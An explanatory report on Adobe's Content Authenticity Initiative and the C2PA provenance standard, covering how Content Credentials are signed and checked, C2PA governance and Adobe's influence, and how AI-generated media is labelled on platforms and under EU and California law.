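# Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and the C2PA Standard: Leadership, Adoption and Criticism

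## What are the Content Authenticity Initiative, C2PA and Content Credentials?

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is an Adobe programme that promotes provenance records for digital media and maintains free software for making and reading them. These records, called Content Credentials, are packets of signed data that accompany a picture, video, sound recording or document and state what made it, when, and how people or programs changed it afterwards. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a separate standards body with several hundred members including Adobe, writes the technical rules for Content Credentials.

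### Origins

Adobe, The New York Times Company and Twitter announced the CAI on 4 November 2019. They wanted to keep artists' names attached to pictures as they spread across the web, and to give readers a defence against misinformation. Image generators that anyone could direct with a sentence were still a couple of years away, which partly explains why the design is not specific to AI. The record has one place for whatever made the file, whether a camera or an AI model.

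Microsoft and the BBC were meanwhile leading a parallel effort, Project Origin. Introductory slides from C2PA describe the CAI as building a system for the history of digital media in general, and Project Origin as building a pipeline for certifying and tracking news. The two overlapped, since a press photograph edited in Photoshop falls within both, and on 22 February 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA to write one standard. Both earlier efforts continued, and the C2PA charter names them as partner organisations whose requirements inform the specifications. Dublin Core, a metadata standards organisation, describes the CAI as responsible for adoption and C2PA for specification. C2PA is legally a project within the Linux Foundation, and the companies on its steering committee approve what it publishes.

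C2PA released a draft in September 2021 and the first full specification in January 2022. The current version is 2.5, released on 9 October 2026. New versions now come out quickly. Version 2.3 dates from December 2025, and C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a guide for organisations adopting the standard, still listed 2.4 as current in July. Much of the change extends the credentials to more types of content. Version 2.3, for example, added live video and plain text documents. A validator, the software that checks a credential, has to support only one version and may skip anything it does not recognise, so two validators can show different amounts of detail for the same file.

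### Making the record

Suppose a woman photographs a flooded street with a phone that supports Content Credentials. The camera software first writes assertions, which are single statements about the file. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives a similar example in which the camera records information about itself, a thumbnail of the picture, and the data that ties the record to the photograph. C2PA (2025), in a paper answering common questions about the standard, counts 20 standard assertions and notes that companies may define their own. The only two compulsory assertions are a list of actions, in this case just "created", and the tie to the photograph, which C2PA calls a hard binding.

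A hard binding consists of one or more hashes. A hash is a fixed-length number computed from data of any length. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the number has 256 bits, which allows about 10^77 different values. The same data always gives the same number, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Two different pictures could in principle share a hash, but C2PA treats the chance of this, whether by accident or by design, as practically nil in its plain-language explainer.

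The phone uses hashes at two levels. It hashes the image data, leaving out the stretch of the file that will hold the record itself, and puts the result into the hard-binding assertion. Then it hashes each assertion and lists those hashes in a short structure called the claim. Finally it signs the claim. Write H for the hash function, m for the image data, a₁ to aₙ for the assertions and k for the phone's secret key:

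- the hard binding a₁ contains H(m)
- the claim c contains H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)
- the signature is s = Sign(k, c)

One signature over the claim's short list of hashes therefore protects both the picture and the assertions. If someone changes the picture, H(m) no longer matches; if someone changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim; and if someone rewrites the claim to fit, the signature no longer verifies. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, the data structure that holds a Content Credential. The phone embeds the manifest in the JPEG.

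A stranger needs a certificate to know whose signature it is. A certificate authority, an organisation that issues digital certificates, confirms that a key belongs to a particular signer. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the kind that web browsers rely on for secure connections. The signer here is the phone's hardware or software and, by extension, the company that makes it, so the certificate does not identify the woman holding the phone. C2PA left human identity out of the core standard to protect privacy, but it points to extensions that let people add their names.

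Certificates also expire, and a manifest without proof of its date then becomes invalid. To avoid this, the phone can get a time-stamp from an outside authority confirming that the manifest existed at a certain moment. If the flood has knocked out the mobile network, software can add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid. The manifest can also include evidence that the issuer had not revoked (cancelled) the certificate.

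### Editing and publishing

The woman then opens the photograph in an editor and uses a generative tool to remove a parked van. The editor keeps the phone's manifest, checks it, records the result, and writes a second manifest that refers to it. The second manifest lists the phone's photograph as an "ingredient" of the type C2PA calls a parent. An image pasted into the picture would be a component, and the prompt she typed would be an input. The manifest's actions assertion records the removal, and a field called digitalSourceType marks that step as the work of an AI system. Because the pixels have changed, the editor computes a new hash, and it signs the new manifest with its own certificate.

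If she had generated the whole scene from a prompt, there would be no phone capture to record as the parent. The generator would write one manifest with a "created" action, an assertion that the content is AI-generated, the name of the tool and the time.

The edited file now contains both manifests, but a later reader can usually check only the editor's in full, by comparing its hash with the pixels in the file. The phone's hash matches the original photograph, which the file does not normally include. A reader who believes that the picture began in a phone is therefore also relying on the editor's signed note that the phone's manifest was in order when the photograph came in.

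A news site then crops the picture and puts it online. If its publishing system supports the standard, the system adds a third manifest with the edited picture as parent, "cropped" and "published" as actions, and the publisher as signer. If the cropping tool doesn't support the standard, the record omits the crop. C2PA's view is that whoever next signs the file implicitly vouches for the crop too. This keeps the system usable when many of a newsroom's tools don't support it, but the file's history may be missing steps.

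### Checking the record

A reader who wants to know where the flood picture came from can upload it to a validator, such as the free Verify site on the CAI's web domain. The validator recomputes the hashes of the image and the assertions and compares them with those in the newest manifest. It also checks the signature against the signer's public key, the openly available counterpart of the secret one. It then checks C2PA's trust list, which names the certificate issuers whose signatures validators should accept.

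This last step matters because anyone can produce a certificate. A forger could make one in a famous newspaper's name and use it to sign a manifest whose hashes all match. C2PA therefore distinguishes two good results. "Valid" means that the credential is intact and the content is unchanged since signing, though the signer may not be on the list. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on the list, and only this result gives the reader some reason to believe the name attached to the signature.

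C2PA keeps its own list of trusted certificate authorities, separate from the one used by web browsers and the one Adobe maintains for PDF signatures. Certificate authorities join it through the conformance program, C2PA's scheme for certifying that products and issuers meet its rules. Before that scheme existed, validators relied on an interim list, which C2PA froze at the start of 2026. Quinn (2025), in slides for the news-technology body IPTC, explained that pictures signed under an interim certificate while it was in force still count as valid, but against the older trust model, and that C2PA encourages software makers to show the difference. A reader may therefore see different results for two unaltered photographs of the same age, depending on which list was used to validate them.

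Suppose somebody changes one pixel of the published picture in a program that does not support the standard. If the program leaves the manifest in place, the hashes no longer match and the validator reports the credential as invalid. It cannot report which pixel changed or whether the change matters. Forging a street sign in the picture and recompressing the file slightly to save bandwidth both break the match in the same way.

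If the program drops the manifest instead, the validator finds no Content Credentials, and the reader can conclude nothing about the picture's origin. The result is the same for a screenshot of the flood photograph, any photograph from 2005, and a wholly synthetic flood image whose maker deleted the manifest. Deleting it takes no skill, and many platforms strip it from uploads automatically. C2PA's advice on missing credentials is not quite consistent. Its explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials, and warns against judging trustworthiness from their absence alone. Its deployment guide recommends treating content with "missing or invalid" credentials cautiously. Caution makes sense when a credential is invalid, because something has demonstrably changed, but the explainer's position better fits how the system works when a credential is missing.

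### Recovering a lost manifest

Manifests are easily separated from their files, so the standard has an optional second way to connect a file to its record. C2PA defines a Durable Content Credential as one with at least one "soft binding" that lets software find it in a manifest repository, an online store of manifests. The soft binding is either a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound, or a fingerprint, which is a set of measurements of the content that comes out nearly the same for near-identical copies.

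In the running example, the editor would add an invisible watermark to the flood picture before computing the hash, because the watermark changes the pixels. A watermark can hold very little data. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes using it to store a short identifier and an indication of where to fetch the manifest. The editor would also record the watermarking in the manifest and put a copy of the manifest, but not the picture, in the repository. If someone later posts a screenshot of the picture, a validator can read the identifier from the pixels and use it to retrieve the manifest from the repository.

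If there is no watermark, the validator can compute a fingerprint from the screenshot and search for a near match. Near matches can be wrong, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results. A forger can also copy a watermark from a genuine picture onto a fake, making the fake appear to have the genuine picture's history. To detect this, the Content Authenticity Initiative proposes, in *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*, comparing the fake with the fingerprint stored in the genuine picture's signed manifest. The two should not match.

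A recovered manifest is less securely linked to an image than one embedded in an intact file. A screenshot will never match the hash in the recovered manifest, so the link rests on the watermark or the resemblance, and small changes to the image can go undetected. Recovery also works only if someone has stored the manifest and the validator is set up to search the right place. C2PA runs no central repository and lets repository operators set their own privacy policies. As of September 2025, its members were still discussing how a decentralised look-up should work.

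### Provenance and truth

Even a "trusted" result on the untouched file does not show that the street flooded as the caption describes. C2PA says that a file's recorded history can support a judgement about its origin but does not settle whether what the file shows is accurate. The woman may have taken the photograph in another city, or three years earlier than the story beneath it implies, or she may have photographed a screen. The hashes would still match and the signatures would still be valid. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for establishing where images and videos come from, similarly notes that a valid manifest can support a claim about who has handled a file without establishing that the event in it took place.

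The same limit applies to the statements inside the manifest. A signature ties an assertion to a signer and shows that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the assertion is correct. If an editor fails to log the removal of the van, its manifest will still pass every check. The reliability of a "trusted" result therefore depends on how carefully signers behave and how well they guard their keys.

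People can also make the opposite mistake and treat an AI assertion as proof that a picture is fake. The flood picture has an AI assertion because a generative tool removed the van, but the water in the street was real.

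## Who leads the initiative, and how much control does Adobe have over the standard?

C2PA decides which certificate issuers go on the list behind a "trusted" result, so a reader who relies on that result is also relying on C2PA. Adobe holds one of the eleven seats on C2PA's steering committee and cannot pass or block a decision by itself. Adobe runs the CAI, however, and employs its leaders. Adobe's influence over the standard comes more from the posts its employees hold and the free software they maintain than from its vote.

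### The people at Adobe

Scott Belsky, then Adobe's chief product officer, announced the CAI at the company's MAX conference in November 2019. Andy Parsons joined a few months later as its head of engineering and wrote in *Welcome Andy Parsons* that the ideas behind the initiative had been developing inside Adobe for years. He is now the CAI's main public representative, with the title Global Head of Content Authenticity. He also represents Adobe on C2PA's steering committee, according to a 2026 speaker biography from NAB Show, a broadcasting trade fair.

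Other Adobe employees have held more specialised roles. In the standard's early years, Leonard Rosenthol chaired the C2PA technical working group, which drafts the specification, and Santiago Lyon, a former director of photography at the Associated Press, headed the CAI's advocacy and education. Eric Scouten works on the related standards for naming a file's human creator.

Adobe's legal department handles its policy work, and the department's former head, Dana Rao, long supported the CAI. Rao became general counsel in 2018 and later also chief trust officer. Adobe's official biography *Dana Rao* (2024) lists the CAI among the projects he championed. He announced in September 2024 that he was stepping down. The Global Legal Post's *Photoshop-maker Adobe taps streaming platform Roku for next legal chief* reported that Gloria Chen, the chief people officer, filled in from late 2024 until Adobe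 hired Louise Pentland in May 2025. Adobe's *Louise Pentland* lists policy and "ethical innovation" among her responsibilities as chief legal officer but does not specifically mention the CAI.

Anil Chakravarthy succeeded Shantanu Narayen as Adobe's chief executive on 1 December 2026, and Narayen became executive chair. *Adobe picks an enterprise data leader to run Photoshop's owner* (Stan, 2026) notes that Chakravarthy came up through Adobe's marketing and enterprise software and had never run Photoshop.

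### What Parsons and Rao have argued

Parsons (2023) set out the CAI's case in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a written statement to a Senate forum on AI and elections that November. He compared Content Credentials to a nutrition label, which lists what is in a product and leaves the choice to the consumer. He thought a bare "AI" label would inform people poorly. His example was a candidate who uses AI to remove a distracting background from a photograph of herself shaking hands with voters. She really was there, so an "AI" label would mislead people, whereas a credential could show what she had changed.

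The comparison describes the format well, but it leaves out that shoppers can count on finding a nutrition label because many countries require one by law. Content Credentials are optional, and Parsons told the senators that creators could choose what to disclose. He also asked Congress to consider requiring credentials on digital campaign material and to require that provenance data stay with content wherever it goes. He argued that voters would then know to be sceptical of campaign content without a credential. That scepticism would be reasonable if nearly every campaign complied and platforms stopped stripping manifests. Otherwise, it would conflict with C2PA's own warning against judging media by a missing credential.

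Parsons seems to have grown more skeptical of detection, meaning software that tries to spot fakes from the content alone. In his first post for the CAI, he named education, detection and attribution as three pillars of online trust, and said the CAI would concentrate on attribution. In 2023 he told the Senate that "detection is not the answer". He argued that detectors make too many mistakes for the public to rely on them, and that their results often come after millions of people have seen the fake.

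He argues for an open standard mainly because it helps adoption. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, a review published that January, he described open standards and open-source software as a "deliberately hard path". He wrote that they take longer than an ordinary product but are the most important factor in getting others to adopt the system. Adobe also has a commercial interest, and the same review celebrates the launch of its Content Authenticity for Enterprise product. But that interest need not mean Adobe wants to own the standard, since a newsroom has little use for a record that only Adobe's programs can read.

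Rao's reaction to Google joining the steering committee in 2024 fits this view. He called it a "major milestone", according to the MediaPost headline *Google Joins C2PA Steering Committee, Adobe General Counsel Calls It 'Major Milestone'*. Google's arrival reduced Adobe's share of the vote, so Rao was welcoming a loss of formal power for Adobe in return for wider use of the standard.

In the January 2026 review, Parsons also wrote that AI transparency rules had sped up awareness and adoption in 2025 but "did not create this mission". The CAI did begin well before the current wave of AI laws, but Adobe has also lobbied for rules that would spread the credentials. Besides its requests to Congress, it recommended that the Federal Election Commission require Content Credentials or something similar in all federal campaign materials and advertising.

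### How many members the CAI has

Parsons told the Senate in November 2023 that the CAI had more than 2,000 members, and it has grown since. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members* announced that total in mid-2025, eight months after the 4,000th member joined, and the January 2026 review put membership above 6,000.

The gap between the announced totals and the CAI's public list, which names about 1,050 members, is harder to explain because the announcements don't break the totals down. Most likely, the totals include everyone who has signed up, including individuals, while the list covers mainly organisations that agreed to appear on it.

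C2PA's membership is separate from the CAI's and much smaller. In November 2026 C2PA's *Membership* page listed 11 steering members, 37 general members and about 450 contributors. People sometimes confuse the two bodies' numbers. On its fifth anniversary in February, C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" had live applications of Content Credentials. That is more than ten times C2PA's own membership and matches the CAI's. Joining the CAI does not mean releasing a working product, so the figure is a poor measure of adoption. CAI membership also does not bring a vote on the standard.

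### C2PA's rules

On 29 October 2025, the Joint Development Foundation, the arm of the Linux Foundation that houses C2PA, revised C2PA's membership agreement, which includes the group's charter. The Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025) raised the fee for steering members by almost a third from the figure in C2PA's introductory slides of the same year.

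| Level | How to join | Yearly fee, 2025 slides | Yearly fee, October 2025 agreement | Main rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | By invitation | $27,000 | $35,000 | Seat and vote on the steering committee; vote in working groups |
| General | By application | $5,000 | $5,000 | Vote in working groups |
| Contributor | Open to all | $0 | $0 | Takes part in working groups that the committee opens to it; no vote |

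Steering and general members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs extra, though the slides mention a separate tier for non-profits.

The steering committee first tries to reach consensus, which the charter defines as general agreement without sustained opposition. If the chair judges that the committee has not reached consensus, a decision needs yes votes from at least 75% of the active members. An abstention has the same effect as a no because the threshold counts all active members. Each company gets one vote, regardless of how many representatives or subsidiaries it has.

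A decision needs the votes of three quarters of the active members, rounded up. If all eleven current members are active, that means nine votes, so Adobe needs eight allies to pass a decision and two to block one. It could block a decision alone only if no more than three members were active. When C2PA began with six steering members, Adobe needed only one ally to block a decision.

The revised agreement also makes it easier for members to count as active. Under the earlier version from the Joint Development Foundation, a member had to have attended half of the last four meetings. Now a member only needs to have taken part in one meeting, vote or consensus decision, or to have proposed a contribution, in the last three months. This makes it less likely that only a few regular attendees will be able to vote. Eight of the other ten members could also expel Adobe, which could not vote on its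 own removal.

Most technical decisions reach the steering committee from a working group, where Adobe's vote counts for less because general members vote alongside steering members. The threshold there is again 75%, so a contested proposal would need 36 votes if all 48 steering and general members joined the technical working group and stayed active. After the group approves a draft, the steering committee must wait at least 30 days before taking the final vote.

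Adobe also could not easily take the standard with it if it left C2PA. The earlier agreement put contributions to the specification under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse them. It also required members of the technical group to license essential patents without royalties, except those they had formally excluded. Under the revised agreement, existing patent commitments survive a member's departure, and the Joint Development Foundation owns C2PA's trademarks.

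### Who chairs C2PA

The chair decides when there is consensus, organises votes, manages the finances and rules on procedural appeals, so the chair's employer matters. Andrew Jenks of Microsoft was the first chair. He signed the October 2025 agreement as executive director, but *Andrew Jenks*, a speaker page from the Washington think tank ITIF, still listed him as chair for an event on 5 November 2025. By July 2026 Clement Wolf was chair, and C2PA (2026) quoted him in that role when it announced TikTok's promotion to the steering committee. ITIF's *Clement Wolf* lists him as Google's director of responsible AI strategy in Trust & Safety.

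Sony, however, says on the product page for its *Camera Authenticity Solution* that it has been on the steering committee since March 2022 and, as of December 2026, "serves as co-chair". It doesn't name the person in the role. The charter provides for a single chairperson, but it also allows the chair to delegate duties and the committee to approve a new chair. Sony probably began sharing the job with Wolf after July, although it may have replaced one of two existing co-chairs whom C2PA had not announced. Either way, the known chairs have come from Microsoft, Google and Sony, not Adobe.

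### The conformance program and the trust list

Adobe has a more direct role in the conformance program, which determines who can produce credentials that validators will trust. Anyone may build software to the standard without joining C2PA. But C2PA says a company must put its product through the program to receive a C2PA signing certificate and appear on the official list of conforming products. The company signs a legal agreement, fills in a form and undergoes an assessment before C2PA lists the product.

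Scott Perry, founder of the consultancy Digital Governance Institute, helped design the program and described how it works in a May 2025 talk, summarised in Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025). The steering committee has final authority, and a Conformance Task Force, co-chaired by Parsons, administers the program. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* names Yogesh Deshpande of Arm and Sherif Hanna of Google as the other co-chairs. Keyfactor's *Jason Slack*, an undated biography, lists Jason Slack of Truepic as a co-chair, so the line-up may have changed.

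The co-chairs help run a program that judges their own employers' products as well as those of competitors. Google's Pixel 10 phone, for instance, was the first device to reach the highest level of conformance then available. Sharing the chair makes it hard for Adobe to favour itself, but it does not make the judges independent of the companies they judge. The co-chairs had less to judge in the program's first phase, because companies declared for themselves that they met the requirements. In November 2025, *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) listed independent assessment as planned for the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark.

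The program has at least made control of the trust list more formal. Adobe created the Verify website, which used the interim list. C2PA (2025) described the trust list it used before the conformance program as "internally maintained & unofficial". The new list has a public certificate policy, and C2PA governs both it and a second list, for time-stamping authorities, through the program. To keep a rival's certificate issuer off the list today, Adobe would have to persuade people from other companies.

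### Software and creator identity

Adobe's influence is harder to measure in the free software that the CAI maintains. Developers can add Content Credentials to an app by writing their own code from the specification, but using the CAI's tools is quicker. The CAI also runs the open-source community around these tools and, with a company called Pixelstream, launched a course that teaches developers how to use the standard. Where the specification leaves room for interpretation, Adobe's reading is therefore likely to spread to many products without a vote. Another company could copy and change the open-source code, but it would then have to maintain its own version as the standard evolved.

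Adobe also helps shape how credentials identify people. Quinn traces this work to January 2024, when C2PA removed identity features from version 2.0 of its core standard. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), now changing its name to C3A, took them over. It has belonged to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a separate standards body, since March 2025. Perry co-chairs the group and has presented its specifications and plans with Scouten. The group also works on descriptive metadata and statements about whether AI developers may train on a file.

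CAWG's identity assertion adds an optional signature for the person or organisation behind the content, alongside that of the camera or editing program. A news publisher can sign with its own certificate. Individual creators rarely have one, so CAWG lets a company gather evidence about them, such as a social media account, a website or an identity document, and sign on their behalf. Adobe's Content Authenticity app does this. Readers who see a photographer's name in a credential from the app are relying on Adobe's check of the photographer's identity, which gives Adobe a kind of authority that its vote in C2PA does not.

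Perry and Scouten present this method as a temporary measure until better technology is available. One proposal for a later version is an "identity hook". Software would create a separate pair of keys for each picture, and the photographer would privately keep the link between the two. The photographer could later prove authorship of one picture without revealing who made any of the others. Creators would also have more control over their identity information, so they would have less need for a company like Adobe to vouch for them.

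### The other large members

Google now has at least as strong a formal position in C2PA as Adobe. Both have a seat on the steering committee and have supplied a co-chair of the conformance task force, but Google has also supplied the coalition's chair. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. Together with Google and Microsoft, they hold six of the eleven seats. Decisions need nine votes, so any three of these six companies can block one, but the six can't pass one on their own. The remaining seats belong to Adobe, the BBC, Sony, Truepic and the advertising group Publicis.

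These companies also have power that does not come from the charter. Adobe makes editing software and image generators, but it does not run a large social network or make phones. Adoption is voluntary, so the steering committee could not force Meta or TikTok to show credentials to users. Adobe needs these companies more than they need Adobe, which probably limits its control more than the 75% rule does.

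The voting rules leave smaller organisations with much less say. The BBC is the only news organisation on the steering committee. The Associated Press and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, are general members, so they can vote on a draft in a working group but not on its final approval. The New York Times helped found the CAI, but it is a contributor to C2PA and has no vote. Members may not disclose unpublished discussions without permission, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often Adobe, or any other company, gets its way before a vote.

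## Is AI-generated media labelled with Content Credentials in practice?

Several of the largest AI companies now attach Content Credentials to much of what their tools generate, but social media users often see no sign of the credentials. This failure usually happens after a file leaves the generator, because the platform where someone posts it has to read the manifest, keep it, and tell viewers what it contains.

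### AI generators

Adobe attaches Content Credentials to images from its own generator, Firefly. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began adding them in 2024, starting with images from DALL·E 3. It later extended them to newer image models and to Sora, its video tool. By May 2026, OpenAI had completed C2PA's conformance program. Google has been adding credentials to more and more of its AI tools, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling*.

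Some AI-generated media still lacks Content Credentials. OpenAI's help page *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* states that coverage varies by product, model, file type and export method. In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor a Content Credential. Apps built on that version could therefore release unmarked video.

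Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, but its Meta AI assistant did not seem to attach Content Credentials in March 2026. Instead, it used an older IPTC metadata field that marks a picture as AI-generated. The field has no signature, so anyone can edit it without leaving a trace.

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would also put SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, on images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. The aim was for images to keep a provenance signal even if they lose their metadata. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July. Its help page lists the watermark as the only provenance signal on audio, so sound clips from ChatGPT carry no C2PA manifest.

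Constantin (2026) reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google had put SynthID on more than 180 billion images and videos by October. This figure is a count of watermarks and does not show how many of those files also had a Content Credential.

### Cameras

Credentials on real photographs matter for AI labelling too, because they give viewers something to compare unlabelled pictures with. Google's Pixel 10 adds them to every photo taken in its built-in camera app, and 9to5Google reported in May that Google was bringing them to video on the Pixel 8 and later models. Photographers with Sony cameras must instead buy and install a signing licence, which costs $24.99 a year and covers only still images. Sony's PXW-Z300, a professional video camera, can add credentials to video, and the Content Authenticity Initiative counted it among the main advances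 of 2025.

Sony partly addresses two problems that the standard leaves open. Its cameras record information that helps show whether the subject was three-dimensional, which should catch someone photographing a fake on a screen. Photographers can also get an online report on a picture and post the link beside it. The link still works if a platform strips the manifest, but viewers have to click on it.

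In September 2026 Apple introduced a separate design, Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The photographer has to switch it on. According to Apple (2026), the camera sensor then restarts in a mode where its own software cannot change the pixels, and the sensor signs the raw data before passing it to the phone's operating system. The phone also collects a signed time-stamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average. The last one before the photo gives the earliest time it could have been taken, and another collected afterwards gives the latest.

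The signed data works like a film negative. If the photographer chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a server system designed so that even Apple cannot see the data. The servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make a viewable picture, and sign the result, called a reference image. Every reference image has the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether two images came from the same phone. The photographer can edit the ordinary version and keep the reference image for comparison.

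Apple argues that C2PA-based systems sign a picture too late, after software has processed it, and that a failure anywhere in the later chain of edits can go unnoticed. This criticism has some force, since the reader in the flood example had to trust the editor's claim that the phone's manifest was in order. But Apple avoids the problem partly by attempting less. A reference image shows what the sensor recorded, and viewers have to work out for themselves what somebody changed afterwards.

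Sam Gregory, executive director of WITNESS, helped develop C2PA's assessment of potential harms, and Apple briefed him before launching Reference Image. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, called the capture method "the most reliable yet seen" for ensuring that a photo shows reality. He praised Apple for separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity and for allowing fraudulent images to be revoked, but noted that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) raised the same weakness and objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The feature's reach is limited for now because it is optional and works only on two expensive phones. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image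 Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reported that it also launched with restrictions in China and the EU.

### Keeping the credential during upload

Washington Post reporters generated one video with Sora, confirmed that the file had a Content Credential naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight social media platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube showed a warning, which viewers had to open the video's description to see. It said "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

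The test used only one video, but the result was the same on the eight platforms, and several of their owners sat on C2PA's steering committee. A platform can also read a manifest during upload, add its own label and then discard the manifest. Viewers on that platform would still learn that AI was involved, but anyone who downloaded the file would have no manifest to check.

Some credentials disappear even earlier. While preparing its guide to AI labels, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before posting it elsewhere could strip the metadata, as could cropping. People can therefore remove credentials without intending to deceive anyone.

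### Showing it to viewers

In October 2025, Indicator published an audit of visible AI labels on social media. Over three weeks, Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

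The audit measured visible labels, which platforms might base on Content Credentials, watermarks, other metadata or their own detection software. The 33% figure therefore does not measure how often credentials survive. Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator that platforms displayed C2PA data inconsistently because many read it but sometimes use it only internally. He expected more of them to start displaying it in the coming months.

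Mantzarlis ran a second, smaller audit in March 2026. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* covers more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's follow-up, *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), explains why many of the labels were missing.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | IPTC's explanation |
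|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Reads C2PA data but not the older IPTC field, so it missed Meta's images |
| Pinterest | 67% | Reads both, but could not interpret Google's more complex C2PA data |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled everything from OpenAI; missed Meta's images |
| TikTok | About 33% | Missed Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Seems to read the older IPTC field but not C2PA data |

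LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but for different reasons. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's files but not Google's. If the posts were split about evenly among the three companies, each platform recognised nearly every file from the two companies whose files it could read, and none from the third.

That is fairly encouraging, because software that doesn't read a format is easier to fix than unreliable detection. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both kinds of metadata. But part of the problem is the standard itself, since Google and OpenAI were using different versions of the C2PA specification. Instagram has since said it will support C2PA, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*.

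In July 2026 C2PA announced that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, but this count is a poor measure of coverage. It combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that creators add themselves, with no breakdown, and C2PA did not say how many AI-generated items TikTok had missed. If TikTok were still catching only a third, as in the March audit, 3 billion labels would mean about 6 billion misses. That figure is only an illustration, because the audit's sample was far too small and artificial to support an estimate.

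### Checking a file yourself

Viewers who see no label can try a checking tool. Google (2026) said on the day of OpenAI's SynthID announcement that it was extending checks for both SynthID and Content Credentials to Search and Chrome. Search Engine Journal reported that SynthID checks reached Search that day and that users could ask "Is this made with AI?" about a picture. Credential checks started in the Gemini app, with Search and Chrome to follow. OpenAI released its own page that checks for both signals, at first only in images from OpenAI.

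Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public in October. It recognises watermarked media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cites a test by DeepMind researchers. They detected one version of the image watermark 99.72% of the time after the most damaging alterations they tried, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images. Google ran that test itself, on a version meant for partner companies, so the public site may perform differently.

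The SynthID detector also gives much less information than a Content Credential. It shows whether the watermark is present, but not whether AI made the whole file or only edited it. The flood photograph with the van removed could give the same result as a flood scene generated from a prompt. In the Durable Content Credentials design, by contrast, a reader can use the watermark to find the full manifest.

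The UK government is trying credentials as a way to show that its own material is genuine, rather than to label AI-generated media. Government Communications, the civil service's communications body, announced on 6 October 2026 that it would test them on some of its digital content over the following weeks. It sends readers to Adobe's Inspect tool to check the files. The trial may help journalists who get a file directly from a government website, but it will do less for someone who sees the same picture on a platform that strips manifests. The announcement does not mention a watermark as a backup.

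### What viewers make of the labels

The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage which found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. That finding is about plain labels. With a Content Credential, viewers have to do more: find it, understand who signed it and judge whether the listed edits matter. Fewer experiments have tested how well people do this, and the Content Authenticity Initiative conceded in its January 2026 review that "user experiences must continue to improve".

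Missing labels may mislead people more than confusing labels do. Suppose that half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated and that the platform never labels a real photograph by mistake. At LinkedIn's March labelling rate, about 25% of the unlabelled pictures would be AI-generated. At Instagram's rate, it would be 46%, so a viewer could learn almost nothing from the lack of a label. Someone who had learned to trust labels might still take a missing label as a sign that a picture was real.

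### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has required labelling since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generators must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a form that machines can detect. People and organisations that use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. These duties are narrower than the one EBU Spotlight (2026) describes, which is to label all AI-generated or modified content. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for generators already on the market, so the deadline for older systems may be later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual revenue.

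Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, has required companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. Large online platforms must show users the provenance data in files from 1 January 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones must offer a way to record it from 2028.

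Neither law names C2PA. The EU Act leaves the method open, so a watermark can count, while California's law refers to widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA's standard fits that description well, but a rival standard could qualify too. California's law also requires the hidden disclosures to be very hard to remove where technically feasible. A manifest alone would probably not meet that requirement, so companies have a legal reason to add a watermark.

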